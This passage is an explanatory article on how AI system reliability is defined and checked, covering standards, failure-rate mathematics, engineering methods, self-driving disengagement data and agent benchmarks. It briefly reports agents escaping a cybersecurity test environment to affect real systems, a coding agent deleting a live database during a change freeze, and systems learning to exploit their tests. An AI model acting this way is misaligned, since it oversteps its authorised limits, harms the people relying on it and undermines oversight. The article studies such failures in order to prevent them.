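# How the reliability of AI systems is defined and checked in use over time

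## What reliability means for an AI system

The reliability of an AI system is its ability to do what people require of it, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for equipment such as flight controls and reactor protection systems, where they can specify what a part must do and count how often it fails. Organisations now apply the term to chatbots, programs that read medical images, driverless cars and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The users, incoming data and surrounding software of these systems keep changing after release, so a system that once met its requirements can later fail to meet them even though no part of it has worn out.

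### The standard definition

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over "a given time interval" and "under given conditions". The definition appears in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) and comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. NIST adds that reliability is a goal for the overall correctness of the system's operation, and that the period can include "the entire lifetime of the system".

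Anyone who calls a system reliable in this sense needs to state four things. One example is an AI agent that handles refund requests for an airline.

1. A reliability claim names the required function. For the refund agent, this might be to approve or refuse each request as the airline's published policy directs.
2. It says what counts as failure, meaning an outcome or action that breaks the stated requirement, whoever stated it. A wrong refusal plainly qualifies. A correct decision that exposes another passenger's booking qualifies only if somebody wrote privacy into the requirement.
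3. It gives the conditions, for instance requests in English from passengers with a booking number, under the current policy. Engineers call the stated conditions the operating envelope.
4. It gives the period, which need not be in hours. Exposure is the amount of use over which people count failures, and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, task-hours or calls to software tools as possible units.

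ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, has a shorter definition. As quoted in ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new specification, reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The word "intended" keeps the required function, at least loosely, but the definition omits failure, conditions and a period. "Consistent" implies repetition, but the definition does not give a number of attempts. A claim in this form is hard to refute because it does not specify how many failures, in how much use, would show it to be false. A later clause of the same standard, in the proposal's paraphrase, ties reliability to correct output during the system's "operation stage", which supplies a rough period but still no conditions. The proposal itself uses the fuller definition,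 with designed function, absence of failure, intended period and given conditions.

On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor to its framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the US administration is trying to establish in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the structure and core attributes of the 2023 version, remains compatible with it and covers agents and generative AI more fully. A sharp change in the meaning of reliability is therefore unlikely, though NIST could still reword the definition. Comments close on 8 February 2027, and the 2023 wording remains the adopted one until NIST issues a final text.

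### Reliability as a probability

Engineers express reliability as a function of time, R(t), which is the probability that a system runs without failure up to time t. R(t) starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall as t grows, so the statement "the system is 99% reliable" is incomplete without a time period.

How fast R(t) falls depends on the failure rate, λ, which is the chance of failure per unit of time for a system that has survived so far. Suppose λ is constant. Cut the period t into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices shrink, this product approaches

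R(t) = exp(−λt).

If a system has a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours, its chance of running for 100 hours without failure is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Although it averages 1,000 hours between failures, its chance of running that long without one is only exp(−1), or about 37%.

Many AI systems work through a series of tasks. If each task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is p^n.

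| Success per task | 10 tasks without failure | 100 tasks without failure | 1,000 tasks without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that succeeds on 95% of tasks has about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without a failure, even though 95% would be a high mark in most examinations. If it succeeds on 99.9% of tasks, the chance rises to about 90%.

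These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent, and real failures often cluster. A system that fails on every task one day in twenty and never otherwise also has an average success rate of 95%, but its chance of completing a given day's 100 tasks without failure is 95%, not 0.6%. Dependence can also make a system less reliable than the calculation suggests. Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors would both miss only 0.25% of them if their misses were independent. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and in that case multiplying their separate failure probabilities underestimates the chance that they all fail.

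### Neighbouring properties

Accuracy is the property people most easily mistake for reliability. NIST adopts a definition of accuracy as the closeness of results to true values, or to values accepted as true. An accuracy score does not refer to a period of time, and an average score does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) compares two agents that are both 60% accurate. One succeeds on the same tasks every time, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so there is no such pattern for its users to learn.

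Rabanser and colleagues argue that the distinction between accuracy and consistency will still matter as models improve, unless they become perfectly accurate. A model that is always right is also always consistent, but even 99.9% success per task leaves roughly a one in ten chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks.

A system is valid if it is fit for its purpose. NIST takes its definition of validation from the ISO 9000 standard, which defines it as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A model may predict patients' medical bills very reliably but be a poor guide to which patients are ill, in which case it would not be valid for hospital triage.

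NIST, quoting TS 5723, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and extends the goal to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. A reliability claim covers only the conditions it names, so a system can be reliable in a narrow range of conditions and fragile just outside it. The sources disagree about whether robustness is part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues make it one of reliability's four dimensions, and the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 in effect does the same by listing it as a sub-characteristic. The ISO/IEC proposal cites that standard but states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is robust. Keeping the two separate seems better, if only because it forces whoever publishes a figure to say which conditions it covers.

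A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A delivery robot that stops whenever its sensors disagree may be safe but unreliable, because it hurts nobody but makes very few deliveries. A system can also be reliable but unsafe if it does exactly what its specification requires and the specification overlooks a hazard.

The ISO/IEC proposal excludes even factual correctness from reliability assessment, which seems to conflict with NIST's phrase "overall correctness". The two positions are compatible only if the definition of failure already includes wrong answers. A reliability figure that ignored wrong answers would be nearly useless for a system built to answer questions.

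A reliability claim can be about a model or the system it belongs to. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that people set. A model is a mathematical or other representation of a process or of data, and is one component of such a system. In practice, the system also includes the data, software, tools, procedures and people that the model works with.

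Pan and colleagues give an example of why the system's boundary matters. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. Separate inspections of the retrieval software, the model and the technician might have found no fault. The failure is one of the whole system, and a test of the model alone would probably have missed it.

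### Gathering the evidence

The work of checking such claims is usually called TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Evaluation means judging the results against a purpose. Verification means comparing the system with its written specification, and validation means comparing it with the needs of the intended use. A system built faithfully to a mistaken specification therefore passes verification but fails validation. Usage varies, and the terms are still under discussion. NIST invited comment on the definitions of all four in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building assessments around an organisation's own goals.

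The ISO/IEC proposal distinguishes testing from reliability estimation. Testing determines whether an output matches the expected one, whereas a reliability estimate is the likelihood, based on the system's record of failures, that it will run without failure for a specified period. Testers can contribute to that estimate if they record how much use they observed and under what conditions, since a pass rate alone includes neither.

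### Why AI strains the definition

A working relay does the same thing each time it receives the same input, but many AI models produce their outputs partly by chance. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. One successful test of such an agent proves little, since the pass may have been luck. Testers therefore have to measure run-to-run consistency, which is whether repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome. They also have to define what the system is required to do first, because variation is not always a defect. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use.

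Requirements, though, are often vague. No one can count failures against an instruction to "be helpful to customers". Some cases are easy to classify afterwards, such as the Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which Pan and colleagues cite, but others are not. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a reasoning failure, and they count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. A deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use in a particular place, might well score both cases the other way if it bought the system to reduce the number of calls its staff must take. The same system with the same log of events would then have two different values of R(t), and more data would not reconcile them.

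Change over time is a further difficulty. A bearing's failure rate climbs as the metal wears, and engineers have long experience of modelling that climb. When λ varies, the formula becomes

R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du),

where the integral adds up the failure rate over the whole period. A model's stored parameters do not wear with use. Its failure rate can nevertheless jump overnight because the developer, the organisation that builds the system, has shipped an update, or because a supplier has renamed a field in a database. It can also creep upwards through drift, a change after release in the inputs or in how they relate to correct answers. Wear follows a curve that engineers can estimate from earlier bearings of the same type. A supplier's decision to rename a field follows no such curve.

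For this reason, Pan and colleagues hold that evidence remains valid only while the failure definition and operating conditions stay materially the same, and that a change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's reference to a system's "entire lifetime", because a system that receives a new model every few months has no single configuration whose failure rate could apply from release to retirement. A claim about its reliability over that lifetime must partly be a claim that somebody will notice changes, test again and make repairs. The vocabulary standard's life cycle model allows for this by listing monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation as stages between deployment and retirement.

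People disagree about what would show that a particular AI system is reliable. On the engineering view, reliability means operating without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and the evidence is the number of failures relative to how much the system has been used. The standard-test view treats reliability as measured behaviour, which researchers establish by running systems repeatedly on shared tasks under varied conditions. The in-context view treats reliability as a judgement about a system in one particular setting, which must be made with the people who use the system there, answer for it or live with its results.

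## The engineering view: failure-free operation under stated conditions

The best reason for treating an AI system like any other engineered item is that engineers can measure its reliability without fully understanding how it works. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures over hours of use, without explaining what caused each one. Engineers cannot fully understand a large neural network by inspecting it, but a deployer can still specify the system's job, define failure, state the operating conditions and count failures during use.

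Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, argue that the methods their field uses on machinery and software carry over to AI if engineers reinterpret some of the terms. They write that a practitioner "does not need a new statistical method to begin". The approach produces claims that later use can prove wrong. It also helps settle questions that an average test score cannot, such as whether last month's update helped or whether an agent may now issue refunds without a person's approval.

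### Failure definition, envelope and evidence

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The failure definition has to cover how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. For an agent, that brings in policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. Severity matters too, since most failures of agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A simple measure is

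risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

Suppose one agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, at an average cost of $50 per violation, and another does so once in 100,000 tasks, at an average cost of $5,000. The expected cost is five cents per task for both, but the rarer violation is much harder to measure because a tester who runs 10,000 tasks will probably never see one.

The stated conditions cover the intended users, the range of inputs, the tools the system relies on, the changes its deployer expects and the attacks it should withstand. Makers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition of the term as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including limits on geography and time of day and the presence of certain road features.

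Evidence of reliability combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. A failure rate applies only to the configuration it was measured on, so the evidence is out of date once the system changes. A new model may make fewer mistakes on average but make them on different requests, and an edited prompt can change which cases the refund agent passes to a person. The document collection matters as much as the code. After the airline adds a new policy to the files the agent searches, the same question can retrieve a different rule even though the software is unchanged.

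Pan and colleagues want measured results for the exact configuration in use and a written record of every change. Retesting only the parts that a change affects is easier with a pump than with a language model. Every answer from the model depends on the prompt, so it is hard to predict which answers an edit to the prompt will change. A deployer will probably need a standing set of tests to run after every change, even those that look trivial.

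### What the classical methods become

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a table that engineers fill in before release. For each way a part can fail, they write down the likely causes, the effects, the signs that would reveal the failure and the controls that would prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues extend the exercise to four levels:

- Technical components can fail, as when a model makes a wrong prediction or a database changes format.
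- The operational loop can fail even though each output looks plausible. An agent may choose the wrong tool, trust an outdated memory or retry without end.
- An agent's conduct can break the limits of what somebody authorised it to do.
- A network of agents, or the people governing it, can let errors spread or leave nobody checking.

A single incident can involve failures at all four levels. In some recent cybersecurity evaluations, agents found a way out of the test environment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues assign the open exit path to the component level, the agents' failure to stop at the boundary to the operational loop, the unauthorised effects to conduct, and the weak supervision of the test to governance.

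One row of Pan and colleagues' table covers unsafe actions. The causes include ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and having no way to undo a step. Warning signs include attempts to access credentials or issue a destructive command. The controls are narrow permissions, human confirmation, a way to roll back changes and an independent check that the agent cannot switch off. They recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as for a junior operator, but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted software account.

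Once an AI system is in use, engineers run a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff log each failure, find its cause, make a correction and check whether it worked. For AI, the correction may be retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission. Each entry must include the AI system's version and its exposure (how much it has been used) so that engineers can compare failure rates before and after the correction.

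Engineers make that comparison when they study reliability growth. They plot N(t), the cumulative number of failures up to time t. If exposure is steady and the corrections work, the curve flattens. Pan and colleagues treat every update to an AI system as a repair, so engineers can check its effect on N(t). Suppose the refund agent makes 30 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests before an update and 18 in 10,000 after it. The rate has fallen by 40%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten, so the airline should wait for more data before announcing an improvement.

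The analogy with repair has a weak point. A mechanic who replaces a seal rarely damages the motor, whereas retraining can remove abilities that a model had before. Some of the standard growth curves do not even allow for this. The Musa–Okumoto model, one of several that Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, apply to self-driving cars, has a failure rate of

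λ(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t),

with both constants positive, so the rate can only fall as time passes. An engineer who fits this curve to a system that has become worse will get a poor fit or a flat line, but never a rising one. Pan and colleagues recognise the danger for systems that modify themselves. A change that the system keeps may damage earlier capabilities, and a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the test. They want each such change to have a version number, an independent test and a before-and-after comparison of N(t), with a person confirming any change of consequence.

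Accelerated testing transfers less completely to AI. Engineers run a lamp hot so that it fails in weeks instead of years. For AI, Pan and colleagues list three ways to hasten failure: run more tasks, supply harder or corrupted inputs, or make the surroundings worse, for instance by breaking a tool. These fit into the test-planning step of SMART, a statistical framework from *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021). Engineers can often use physics to relate a lamp's life at high temperature to its life in a living room, but no comparable law relates an agent's failure rate under corrupted inputs to its rate in ordinary use. The tests can still show how a system degrades and whether people detect and contain the failure in time, which are the purposes Pan and colleagues give for them.

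### A written reliability case

Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write a reliability case before they give a system more autonomy. A reliability case is a structured argument that sets out the claim, its conditions and its evidence in one document. Their example covers self-driving test cars in California. The table below condenses it and adds a hypothetical one for an airline's refund agent.

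| Heading | California test cars | Refund agent (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Drive on public roads under the state's testing rules | Approve or refuse refunds as the published policy directs |
| Operating envelope | California public roads, December 2017 to November 2019, four manufacturers | Requests in English with a booking number, under named versions of the model, prompt and policy |
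| Failure definition | An exit from autonomous mode, as distinct from a crash | A wrong decision, or disclosure of another passenger's data |
| Metrics | Events per mile, monthly trend, scatter of the counts | Failures per 1,000 requests, by severity |
| Tests and data | Field reports that the state requires | Replayed past requests, then audits of a sample of live ones |
| Monitoring | Monthly event rate relative to mileage | Weekly failure rate, tool errors and staff overrides |
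| Limits and renewal | Ignores differences between cars; one manufacturer drove little; collisions need a separate analysis | Expires on any change to the model, prompt, policy or booking software |

The row on limits and renewal shows the clearest difference between a reliability case and a certificate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) takes a similar view of the safety cases it now requires from makers of self-driving vehicles. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the system's lifecycle, and the department deleted the word "completed" from its definition.

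### The disengagements of 2017–2019

California has run a testing programme for self-driving cars since 2014, with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. Under the rules of the time, manufacturers had to report each car's monthly mileage and every disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode because the technology failed or the driver had to take control to operate safely. From December 2017 the reports included the exact date of each event. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the public repository that now distributes the files.

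The record covers 479 disengagements over two years and about 4.3 million miles driven by cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. It is useful as a worked example of the method, but the figures are old and don't indicate how well any company's cars drive today. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that test fleets in the state covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 alone.

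Pan and colleagues add up the events for each manufacturer m in each month t and fit the model

N_mt ~ Poisson(exp(α_m + β_m t) · x_mt).

Here N_mt is the number of disengagements and x_mt is the number of miles driven, which measures exposure. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a given rate. The rate per mile is exp(α_m + β_m t), so a fleet that drives twice as far should have twice as many disengagements if nothing else changes. With slope β_m, the rate per mile changes by a factor of e^(β_m) each month, and a factor below 1 means reliability growth.

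| Manufacturer | Cars | Miles | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Standard error (corrected) | Scatter φ | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | 2.03 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | 1.09 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | 2.99 | −13.6% |
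| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | 1.12 | +0.8% |

The numbers of cars and miles come from Hong and colleagues, who had analysed the same events earlier. Waymo has the most disengagements of the four but the fewest per mile, with one in about 12,000 miles compared with one in about 1,700 for Zoox.

Even the rates per mile cannot be used to rank the companies fairly. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco and Cruise on the city's urban streets, and the files do not include speed or type of road. "California public roads" covers a wide range of driving conditions, and some of the difference between manufacturers may come from where they chose to drive.

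The trends depend on the scatter. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a month with an expected count of nine should typically come out within about three of nine. Pan and colleagues check this with the Pearson statistic,

φ = (1/d) Σ (y − μ̂)² / μ̂,

where y is a month's actual count, μ̂ is the count the model predicts and d is the number of months minus the number of fitted constants. If the Poisson assumption holds, φ is close to 1. For Waymo it is 2.03, which means that the monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model allows. Months that vary this much carry less information about a trend than the simple calculation assumes.

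The usual remedy, a quasi-Poisson correction, multiplies the standard error by the square root of φ. Waymo's standard error rises from 0.011 to about 0.016 (0.011 × √2.03), while its slope stays at −0.021. Before the correction, the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and could easily be mistaken for improvement. After the correction, it is only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Cruise and Pony AI still show falling rates after the same adjustment, and Zoox's rate remains flat. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo was to keep monitoring and not to report progress.

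Waymo's cars may still have improved. The best estimate, compounded over 24 months, is a fall of about 40% in disengagements per mile, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. That range is too wide for a company to responsibly announce a result.

Hong and colleagues had reached a more confident conclusion in 2021. They modelled the events car by car and found Waymo's rate falling from near 0.1 per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. The two analyses, which share Yili Hong as an author, give the same likely direction and differ mainly in how sure anyone can be of it. Pan and colleagues warn that monthly totals hide differences between vehicles, but Hong and colleagues tested for such differences and found almost none, so the extra scatter more likely comes from events that bunched together in time, changes in the fleet or changes of route. A flexible curve that could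 bend up and down also fitted Waymo's record markedly better than any smooth curve did, as expected if the rate wandered instead of declining steadily.

The car-by-car data also weaken Pony AI's result. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, which put the estimated starting rate at about 10 per 1,000 miles. Much of the large improvement afterwards was in those two cars.

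### Disengagements as a stand-in for danger

The disengagement count includes precautionary takeovers by test drivers even if the car would have coped, and it omits dangerous manoeuvres that the driver fails to notice. A manufacturer could lower its rate simply by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening. Pan and colleagues accept that the measure depends on human judgement and misses hazards that do not lead to a takeover. They also refuse to pool disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more serious, unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity.

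The California DMV has since abandoned the measure, saying that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new rules, manufacturers report a takeover only when it follows a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds reports of hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled.

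This seriously weakens the 2017–2019 data as evidence about safety, but it weakens the method much less. The department replaced a broad definition of failure with a narrower one and still collects exposure data, which is roughly what Pan and colleagues recommend. Companies had asked for the change to avoid reporting routine interventions. One drawback is that someone at the company must now decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. The change also means that nobody can extend a trend line from the old reports into the new ones.

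In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt there and nothing collided. A collision count would therefore have recorded no failure at that site. The department counted more than collisions as failures, and it responded by restricting the conditions under which the cars could operate.

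### Failures that are not random

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, has a more basic objection to applying hardware methods to AI. Hardware components fail at random, for example when radiation disturbs a circuit, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. Counting failures as though they were random, she argues, does not uncover the flaw. She criticizes FMEA in particular because it examines parts one at a time and misses failures that emerge from their interaction. Machine learning adds to the problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

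Pan and colleagues deal with interaction reasonably well. Their version of FMEA includes the links between components, the behaviour of agents and the organisation around them. They also describe a simulation that injected errors into a self-driving car's object detection and localisation modules. A statistical model in which an error in one module raised the error rate of the others fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent.

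Failures can be random even when the flaw behind them is constant, because the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably. If the refund agent mishandles every passenger with two surnames, and 1% of passengers have two, it will fail on about 1% of requests. The airline can measure that rate, but it depends on the passengers as well as the software. If the airline opens routes to Spain, where two surnames are common, the rate will jump although the agent has not changed. Failure rates for AI are therefore usable only with a precise description of the inputs, and they become invalid more easily than failure rates for bearings. Khlaaf is right that the rate alone will not lead anyone to the surname problem, so somebody has to investigate individual failures, as FRACAS requires.

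### Incident lists without exposure

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and related systems, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Kumar and colleagues stress that these records cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the registry has no figure for how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed. The number of records also depends on the publishing habits of the sources, and one independent research site supplied more records than any other source.

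Their own breakdown shows how badly such a list can mislead. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, harm to a real party occurred in 8% of the cases involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. This gap largely reflects how each kind of event became public, so it doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous. Researchers who disclosed or demonstrated a weakness, usually without harming anyone, were the source of 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems.

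Pan and colleagues agree and use incident reports only to classify causes. The reports are useful for that. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as one in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, and found that all 1,054 of the test's cases involve an attacker's instructions. An engineer who built an FMEA from that test alone would leave out accidental deletions.

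### Envelopes for open-ended assistants

A general assistant may be used both to draft contracts and to explain blood tests. Khlaaf argues that without an operating envelope, evaluating the risks of such a model as a whole is intractable. She proposes writing a separate envelope and risk assessment for each intended use. She notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. Pan and colleagues similarly tie every claim to an exact configuration in stated conditions. On this view, a hospital can ask whether the system it built around a model is reliable for summarising referral letters, but the question of whether the model itself is reliable has no answer.

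Narrowing the use does not always produce a usable failure definition. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, notes that general-purpose AI often produces analysis or argument, which has no agreed definition of a correct output. It concludes that findings transfer poorly between settings and that each deployment has to generate its own evidence. Pan and colleagues could accept that conclusion, but the lack of an agreed definition is a problem for them. The engineering view can put a number on invented references in an intelligence summary, because police staff can count them. It has little to offer on whether the summary gave a minor witness too much weight, which staff may never agree on.

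Writing the conditions down also takes a lot of work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts find it harder to specify them as systems and their surroundings grow more complex, and proposes deriving them from operating data instead. A computer can then measure how close a new situation is to the recorded ones and flag it if it falls outside the derived conditions. This would capture combinations of conditions that an expert might overlook, but engineers would still have to show that the system had worked properly in the recorded situations.

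A system can also operate outside the envelope that its deployer has written. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 openly available language models a specific purpose and tested whether they accepted suitable requests and refused the rest. The best scored about 80%, and the Llama-3 models about 24%. Those models are now old, so their scores are not a measure of current ones. But the result supports what Pan and colleagues insist on, which is permissions and checks that operate outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction to stay on topic.

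### The missing records for agents

The California analysis works because the state required companies to report both failures and miles driven. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that nothing equivalent exists for AI agents. The repository that holds the driving data has no records of agents based on language models. Recent experiments have tested how agents handle broken tools, delegated authority and cascading errors, but most used simulated tasks or faults the researchers had created. Researchers can learn from such experiments how agents fail, but not how often they fail in use.

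They want a shared repository that links each failure to the amount of use, the software versions, the tools, the memory and policy settings, and any later correction. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so they call for companies to share data with universities. Until such records exist, they describe their recommended controls for agents as sound practice without "quantified effects on field reliability". The engineering approach has therefore been demonstrated for cars, but for agents it is still only a plan.

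In the meantime, they advise engineers to limit early use to tasks in which a person confirms the result, such as retrieving similar past failures or extracting information from work orders. They also advise requiring human approval for irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in the field. This advice is sensible, and following it would begin to produce the missing records. However, those records would share a weakness with the California data. The number of rejected proposals would depend on how cautious and attentive the reviewer is, much as the number of times a test driver takes the wheel depends on the driver.

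## The standard-test view: reliability as measured behaviour

Hardly any records exist of how often AI agents fail in use, but researchers can give many agents the same tasks and record what each one does. On the standard-test view, this measured behaviour is the evidence of reliability. Much of the testing takes place before release.

Giving every agent the same test avoids one weakness of California's driving data, which came from companies driving on different streets. If two agents attempt the same tasks with the same tools, any difference in their scores comes from the agents or from chance, and testers can reduce the effect of chance by repeating the runs. Other researchers can rerun the test or check its answer key. Testers can also use simulations to find faults, such as paying a refund to the wrong passenger, before they harm anyone. These advantages help a deployer only if the agent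 behaves in the test much as it will in use.

### Testing before release

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks with industry, universities and governments, defines AI reliability as "consistently adhering to behavioral rules across varied circumstances". It acknowledges that reliability needs attention during development, at deployment and in operation. Its working group is starting with the tests that systems must pass before deployment because it considers them "the most concrete opportunity for change". The group looks only at behaviour, meaning a system's answers and actions, because engineers already have ways of managing the underlying hardware and ordinary software.

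MLCommons plans to organise its tests in a grid. The five rows are kinds of rule: functionality, data protection, product safety, frontier safety (which covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons) and psychosocial limits. The two columns are ordinary use and deliberate attack. MLCommons wants every product tested in all ten cells, because an agent that converses freely can in theory fail in any of them. A personal finance assistant might give bad financial advice, but it might also design a virus on request. Khlaaf's approach, which uses a separate envelope for each intended use, could miss such a failure if whoever defined the envelope didn't think of it.

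A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and software can run and score an automated benchmark without a person. NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST writes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Without them, two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark only because one gave the model more time or better tools.

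NIST also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. It considers them particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, and it asked commenters when other kinds of evaluation would work better.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks completed in a single run. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling judge reliability, and concluded that this figure leaves out most of what those industries assess. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

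| Dimension | Metric | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and use of tools vary between runs |
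| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools break, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats or tool interfaces, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
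| Predictability | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency is the measure of run-to-run consistency. Testers run each of T tasks several times and record the success rate p̂ on each. The score is

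C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds in all five scores 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five, because always failing is also perfectly consistent.

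An agent that usually succeeds can still be unlikely to succeed on every run, so a score of 0.36 is less harsh than it looks. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.8, all five runs succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while at least one succeeds 99.97% of the time. Benchmarks that credit the best of several attempts report something close to the larger number. A customer who makes one request has an 80% chance of success.

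Five runs are also too few to measure consistency accurately. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency score of 0, but the formula gives it 0.2 on average after five runs, because some tasks will have the same result four or five times by luck. Adding more tasks does not reduce this bias, but running each task more times does.

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the original wording:

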